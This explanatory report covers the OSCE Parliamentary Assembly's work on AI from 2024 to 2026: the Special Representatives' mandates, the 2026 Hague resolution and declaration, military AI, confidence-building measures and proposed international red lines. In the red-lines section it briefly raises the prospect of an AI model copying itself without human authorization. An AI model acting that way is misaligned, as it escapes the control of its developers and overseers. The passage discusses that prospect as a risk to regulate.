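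Novak's tenure was short and left few public traces. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly reported that in Prague in September 2024 he called for "immediate and co-ordinated international efforts" to manage AI's risks. In her report for Porto, Cardoso credited him only with this speech and called him the "former" Special Representative. In paragraph 140 of the declaration, the members spoke of building on the work of "the current Special Representative", although the post was apparently vacant at the time.

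Federica Onori of Italy took over as Special Representative in September 2025, two months after the Assembly elected Pere Joan Pons of Spain as its President. Like Novak's, her mandate has five points, but the points are different. The table compares Novak's mandate, from the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*, with the one Onori (2026) set out for herself in *Report of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*.

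| Subject | Novak, from August 2024 | Onori, from September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Assembly's own bodies | Co-ordinate with them, especially the economic committee, and explore setting up a committee on AI | Advise the President on challenges and opportunities |
| Outside contacts | Engage governments, companies, universities and international organizations, with a focus on education and digital literacy | Liaise with those who make and carry out AI policy |
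| New developments | Track them and propose policy measures on security | Monitor them and their effect on democratic institutions |
| Parliaments | Share knowledge and good practice, with AI "firmly under human control" | Promote dialogue on governance, ethics and regulation |
| Remaining point | Explore how AI could improve the Assembly's own work | Examine what AI means for security, human rights and governance |

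Onori's mandate is broader in subject than Novak's but less demanding. Novak was supposed to propose policy, while Onori is to examine, monitor, promote and advise. Her mandate also no longer mentions the Assembly's own use of AI, only weeks after members asked their secretariat to try AI translation. Onori could still raise the subject when she advises the President.

Onori has been much more visible than Novak. In December 2025 she spoke at a two-day AI conference in the House of Commons, which the UK Parliament organized with the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative Federica Onori calls for co-ordinated parliamentary oversight* (2025) reports that she argued there that AI crosses borders, so bodies working on human rights, security and democracy have to deal with it together. She also took part in discussions with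 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, including on false information about health.

Onori issued a public statement on AI-enabled abuse of women and children, such as sexual images generated without the victim's consent. This was a useful addition because the Assembly's two Porto resolutions on online violence against women and online crimes against children had not mentioned AI. A law against sharing someone's intimate photographs may not cover an AI-generated picture for which the victim never posed.

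At the Assembly's Winter Meeting in Vienna in February 2026, Onori spoke in the economic committee's debate on "Geoeconomics, Technology, and Security". She remarked that every speaker had mentioned AI (Onori, 2026, *Intervention of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*). The next day she presented her work to the Standing Committee.

### How OSCE bodies use AI

Onori's most informative work concerns the OSCE itself. She spoke with its Conflict Prevention Centre, transnational threats department, media freedom office, and economic and environmental office, among others. Some of these conversations took place during a two-day visit to Vienna in January 2026. The visit aimed to map AI-related work across the organisation, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence advances co-operation on AI governance*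 (2026).

Onori found that OSCE bodies were already working AI into their programmes and operations, but "in a decentralised manner". She listed economic governance, anti-corruption work, support for police and counter-terrorism, early warning of conflict, media freedom, and the analysis of energy and climate data as areas of this work. The officials she met consistently wanted humans to stay involved in decisions.

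She did not name any system, supplier or budget, so the extent of this use is unclear. The list may also mix using AI with advising on it. An analyst who sifts reports of troop movements with AI is using it, whereas a media freedom office may mainly be advising governments about it.

Decentralised use is not bad in itself, since the people who analyse climate data know best what they need, but the stakes differ greatly between offices. An error in a summary of energy statistics is a nuisance, while an early-warning system that misses preparations for an attack, or falsely reports them, could mislead governments in a crisis. Confidential reports from field missions also need protection from outside companies whose software staff use. Common minimum rules, or at least a shared list of the systems in use, would help with both problems. Onori proposed neither in her report. She saw her role as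 explaining the OSCE's expertise to parliamentarians and linking discussions across its fields of work, without duplicating the staff's work.

The Assembly could reasonably ask the OSCE to meet the standards it supported in Porto for governments, such as audit trails and public disclosure for high-risk uses. Onori's mandate gives her no power to demand documents or set rules, so she depends on the co-operation of the officials she meets.

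By February 2026, Onori had given speeches, issued a public statement and an activity report, and built a network of contacts as Special Representative. She did not report that any national law, OSCE decision or internal rule had changed as a result. She had held the post for only five months and had spent much of that time finding out what others were doing.

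## 2026: The Hague texts on AI governance, military AI and red lines

The Assembly adopted its second resolution devoted to AI in The Hague, where some 250 parliamentarians met from 4 to 8 July 2026, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2026). The resolution is mostly about everyday uses of AI, such as those in hospitals and workplaces, while the main declaration contains the stronger requests. In the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *The Hague Declaration and Resolutions* (2026), 14 of the declaration's 216 paragraphs mention AI by name, only one more than in Porto, but the subjects have changed. Tobias Winkler's security chapter, which omitted AI a year earlier, now covers military AI. Paula Cardoso's economic chapter raises the idea of an international agreement on "enforceable red lines".

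### The resolution on AI governance

Federica Onori, the Special Representative on AI, sponsored the resolution. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly reported that the economic committee adopted it "overwhelmingly" on 6 July, but its account includes no vote count or summary of the debate. None of the resolution's sixteen operative paragraphs deals with weapons or the most advanced AI systems.

Several requests concern access. The Assembly recommended public policies to bring fast internet and devices to everyone, particularly in rural and conflict-affected areas (paragraph 14), and encouraged coding bootcamps and hackathons for young people (paragraph 15). Paragraph 16, on older people, is more specific to AI. Members were concerned that those unfamiliar with digital interfaces would lose out as banks, hospitals and public offices come to rely on AI, and they called for "age-sensitive design"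 and human oversight. Older customers may need a way to reach a person more than they need oversight, since a bank's staff can check its chatbot's answers every day without being available to a confused customer. The Assembly did not ask providers to keep a telephone line or a counter open.

In paragraph 17, the Assembly combined familiar requests on women in science with a call for action on the risks women face online, now including "the creation of harmful deepfakes". The word "creation" matters because a law that covers only sharing does not apply to someone who makes such images and keeps them.

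In paragraph 18, on work, members repeated the call for retraining and also called for transparency and accountability when AI makes decisions about employees. The preamble mentions "algorithmic management", in which software allocates shifts or rates performance. A warehouse worker rated as slow by such software should at least be able to find out why, but the members did not say whether she could also challenge the rating.

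In paragraph 19, the Assembly asked for rules on using AI in diagnosis and treatment while protecting patients' privacy. These aims conflict when a hospital wants to train a diagnostic system on its patients' records, and the Assembly did not say whether the hospital would have to ask the patients first.

In paragraph 23, on generative AI and copyright, the Assembly called on States to regulate the sources of training data, ensure "transparent attribution" of AI-generated content, and provide procedures for consent and for complaints about the use of personal or creative material. It did not say what counts as consent. EU copyright law generally lets developers copy works they can lawfully access for data mining unless the owner has opted out, whereas many authors want developers to ask first. A lot of money depends on the choice, since asking first could mean negotiating with millions of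 owners. The Assembly also did not say what should happen to models already trained.

Paragraph 22, on energy, repeats the Porto request for more efficient algorithms and green technology standards almost word for word. The declaration is better on this point. In paragraph 115, the Assembly invited States to take account of the energy use, water use and emissions of large data centres, and encouraged companies to disclose these figures, which it had not done in Porto. Disclosure would still be voluntary and would cover only "material" use, which leaves each company some room to decide what to publish.

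The session's texts contain three versions of the request to counter AI-driven disinformation, in paragraph 21 of the resolution and paragraphs 125 and 210 of the declaration. In paragraph 210, members also asked for safeguards against using digital technologies to promote hatred or "negative stereotyping". A broad rule against stereotyping could cover satire, which the paragraph does not exempt, although members mentioned freedom of expression in the preamble. In paragraph 126, they urged national parliaments to protect minors from harmful effects of AI and to monitor the evidence continuously.

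The resolution's most useful request, in paragraph 25, is for national human rights institutions, which are public bodies independent of the government, to oversee how AI affects people's rights. The Assembly wanted them to have "appropriate access" to documents held by public authorities and private companies, in accordance with national law. In an earlier Dutch case, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents. An outside body could have found the problem much sooner if it had been able to see which factors went into the score.

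However, the request only works where such an institution exists and meets the Paris Principles, the UN's standards on independence and powers. The United States has no such institution, and Onori's own country, Italy, had still not set one up by early 2025. The reference to national law also means a government could comply while keeping the relevant documents closed under its trade secrets law.

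In the preamble, members recalled their 2023 call for AI training for parliamentarians, but they did not repeat it among the requests. Instead, they welcomed parliaments' investment in "their own digital transformation" (paragraph 27), a broad phrase that could cover changes as limited as an improved website.

### Military AI

Several members raised AI when the security committee first discussed Winkler's draft, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA General Committees debate draft resolutions*. The committee agreed to several amendments and passed the chapter by an overwhelming majority. In paragraph 26, members described AI as a "force multiplier" in hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as cyberattacks and election interference. Paragraphs 45, 46 and 51 contain the requests about weapons and armed forces.

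In paragraph 46, the most detailed, the Assembly called on States to keep military AI consistent with international law and accountable, "including through a responsible human chain of command and control". It also asked for legal review, training and rigorous testing, with safeguards against civilian harm, unintended bias, failures and misuse. The wording closely follows a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in The Hague in February 2023 and that more than fifty countries have since endorsed. Many of the governments the Assembly addressed had therefore already promised largely the same measures.

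Most of these States already have a duty to conduct legal reviews under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a country that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Lawyers can review an artillery shell once, but an AI targeting system may change with every software update, so a review from January may not cover the version that soldiers use in June. The Assembly did not say when a State should repeat the review or the tests.

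The phrase about the chain of command is even more open to interpretation. If a commander orders autonomous drones to destroy any tank they find in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours, the chain of command is intact, because a human gave the order and is answerable for it. But nobody looks at each target before a drone strikes, and a drone may mistake a tractor for a tank. Paragraph 46 is compatible with two opposing views of such an order. Some officials and officers consider it acceptable if the commander understands the system and its limits, and point out that exhausted soldiers also make mistakes. Campaigners for a treaty want much closer human control, partly because it is hard to hold a commander responsible for an error that nobody foresaw.

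In paragraph 45, the Assembly called on States to prevent the proliferation of lethal autonomous weapons "in violation of international obligations". The paragraph is mainly about terrorism and the Middle East, and it lists these weapons with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and drones. The Assembly had wanted negotiations on a ban in 2019, but this time it asked for neither a ban nor negotiations, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

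Preventing proliferation means keeping weapons from spreading to new owners, so armies that already have autonomous weapons could keep and improve them. The qualification about international obligations narrows the request further, because no treaty specifically restricted these weapons when the Assembly met. The request would cover a delivery that broke an arms embargo, but not an ordinary sale between two governments. The war in Ukraine is a likely reason for the retreat, since few members would have wanted to outlaw weapons that Ukraine might need. The country depends heavily on drones, some with autonomous functions, and at the same session members adopted a resolution calling it "an Indispensable Security Provider".

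Paragraph 51 suits the OSCE best. In it, the Assembly asked States to develop "confidence-building measures" for AI and other new technologies. Governments use such measures to show each other what their forces are doing, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for an attack. The OSCE already has some in the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement on military transparency whose current version dates from 2011. In paragraph 52, the Assembly asked States to recommit to the document but did not connect it with AI. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto argues that States should draw on it to make military AI more predictable and so reduce the risk of misperception and unintended escalation.

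Under the Vienna Document, for example, a State planning an exercise with at least 9,000 troops normally has to notify the others 42 days in advance and describe the exercise's purpose, dates, area and forces. Governments could add information on AI to these notices, stating whether autonomous drones will take part, how close to the border they will fly and which headquarters can recall them. If a drone then strayed across the border, the neighbouring State would know whom to call and would have reason to suspect a fault before it suspected an attack.

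The threshold would have to change, since a few dozen people can launch a large number of drones. Verification would also be difficult, because inspectors cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software lets it choose its own targets, and no army will readily hand over its code.

Russia is a bigger obstacle. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the Ukrainian border, and said it received no answer. Amending the document requires the consent of all 57 participating States, including Russia. A smaller group of states could exchange notices on AI voluntarily, but this would leave out Russia's army, which its neighbours fear most.

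### Rules and red lines for advanced AI

In paragraph 122, in the economic chapter, the Assembly called for "risk-based and proportionate" rules that ensure accountability, transparency and meaningful human oversight. This is broadly the approach of the EU AI Act, which the Assembly had named as a model in 2024 but did not name here. In the same paragraph, members wanted States to reduce "excessive dependencies" and strengthen their "strategic autonomy", particularly in fields such as health, education and elections. They were concerned that a few countries and companies control chips, rare earths and key AI capabilities (paragraph 73). Safety and autonomy can conflict. If a health ministry replaces a leading American model with a weaker domestic one, it becomes more independent, but its doctors may get worse advice.

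Paragraph 123 is the most ambitious passage on AI in the declaration. The Assembly encouraged States to co-ordinate internationally on advanced AI, for instance by exploring an agreement that would set "enforceable red lines" and strong accountability rules. A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that the agreement would forbid outright. The request is mild, since a government could meet it just by holding talks, but a treaty of this kind would be much stricter than the general frameworks the Assembly had previously supported for civilian AI.

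The members did not define advanced AI or name any red lines, although others had already proposed some. In September 2025 a group of scientists and public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations and asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The organizers' examples included systems that can copy themselves without human permission and the use of AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

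These two examples would need very different enforcement. Governments control nuclear weapons and could promise one another to keep humans in charge of them, although each would have trouble checking the others' secret command systems. A model, however, may copy itself without authorization even if its developer never intended it to. To enforce a ban on this, States would have to agree on tests before release, give somebody the power to inspect companies, and decide what happens when a model fails a test. Even then, a test could miss behaviour that only appears once the model is in use.

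The best argument for red lines is that countries that disagree about AI regulation in general may still agree on a few outcomes none of them wants. A country also cannot fully protect itself from a dangerous system built elsewhere. But a ban restrains only those who accept it. China is not an OSCE participating State, so an agreement that began there would have to bring China in early. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, was also unwilling. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected centralized international control of AI.

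The Assembly's published accounts of the session do not identify who proposed or opposed paragraph 123. Cardoso wrote the draft chapter, and the committee agreed to several amendments before adopting it by 41 votes to 5, so the paragraph could have come from her or from another member. The five members who voted against the chapter may have objected to its criticism of tariffs and of withdrawal from climate agreements rather than to paragraph 123.

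The Assembly did little to publicise the idea of red lines. Its press release on the declaration mentioned AI's role in amplifying threats and "responsible AI governance", but not red lines. On AI, its *News from Copenhagen* (2026) has only the phrase "AI risks".

### The Council of Europe's text

On 24 June 2026, less than two weeks before the session in The Hague, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted Resolution 2662, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*. The Council is a human rights organisation whose 46 member countries all belong to the OSCE. Deborah Bergamini, an Italian member, was the rapporteur. The resolution covers a narrower subject than the OSCE texts, in a more urgent tone. Members thought that AI might be "the most transformative revolution in human history" and that regulation was failing to keep up. They also saw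 benefits for democracy, such as better access to information.

Neither assembly can bind governments, but the Council of Europe also has a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on AI. A country that ratifies it must, for example, assess the risks of AI to human rights and give people a way to complain when AI seriously affects their rights. Members of national parliaments can press their governments to ratify the convention and later ask whether they are complying with it. Onori and her colleagues could have asked for ratification too, since even the United States and Canada have signed the convention, but in paragraph 96 of the declaration the Assembly only took note of "relevant initiatives" at European and multilateral levels.

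However, the convention would not provide what the Assembly wanted in paragraphs 46 and 123. It excludes national defence and leaves each country to decide whether to ban particular uses of AI. Even if every OSCE State ratified it, they would have no common red lines or new rules for military AI.

### The proposed committee and other follow-up

In Porto, the Assembly proposed establishing an ad hoc committee on AI. A year later, in paragraph 28 of the 2026 resolution, it only "proposes considering the creation" of one. The members did not explain the change. Money is a plausible reason, because a committee needs staff, and in the declaration members asked national parliaments for stable funding and voluntary contributions (paragraph 128). The Assembly does not appear to have set up the committee by early December 2026.

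That is a pity, because one of its tasks would have been to compare AI rules across the participating States. Members from a dozen parliaments could have told one another, for example, which labelling laws companies actually follow. A single Special Representative who also works in a national parliament can hardly do this for 57 countries.

The members also did not ask anyone to report on how States carry out the AI resolution. But the same committee did request such reports in another resolution it adopted that day, on the abuse of INTERPOL and financial controls to pursue critics abroad. In paragraph 18, it asked the Special Representative on Political Prisoners to report annually on implementation, including States' responses. Onori already reports on her work, so a similar request in her resolution would have required little extra effort.

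Onori hosted a side event on AI and media freedom on 7 July, according to the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *General Committees complete work and elect leaders for 2026-2027*. She also issued her second report as Special Representative that month. The committees re-elected Winkler and Cardoso as rapporteurs, so both can return to military AI and red lines in their drafts for 2027. Kamil Aydin's new resolution on the online radicalization of youth explicitly builds on the 2024 resolution on AI and terrorism.

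On the governments' side, the OSCE opened its Economic and Environmental Forum in Prague on 10 September with a focus on anticipating new technologies and on science diplomacy (OSCE, 2026). The Assembly had asked for science diplomacy in paragraph 121, but the organisers presumably chose the theme before July, so the forum is not good evidence of the Assembly's influence. The Assembly was due to hold its autumn meeting in Andorra la Vella from 7 to 9 October, according to PABSEC, the parliamentary assembly of the Black Sea countries. No decision on AI from that meeting is publicly known.

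The Assembly addressed its recommendations to the OSCE Ministerial Council, which normally meets in December. No ministerial decision on the Assembly's AI requests was known by 5 December 2026. Russia and the United States would both have to agree to such a decision, so an early move towards red lines is unlikely. Voluntary exchanges on military AI would be easier to start. Any delegation could use its annual written question to ask Switzerland, which holds the OSCE chair in 2026, whether it has raised such exchanges.
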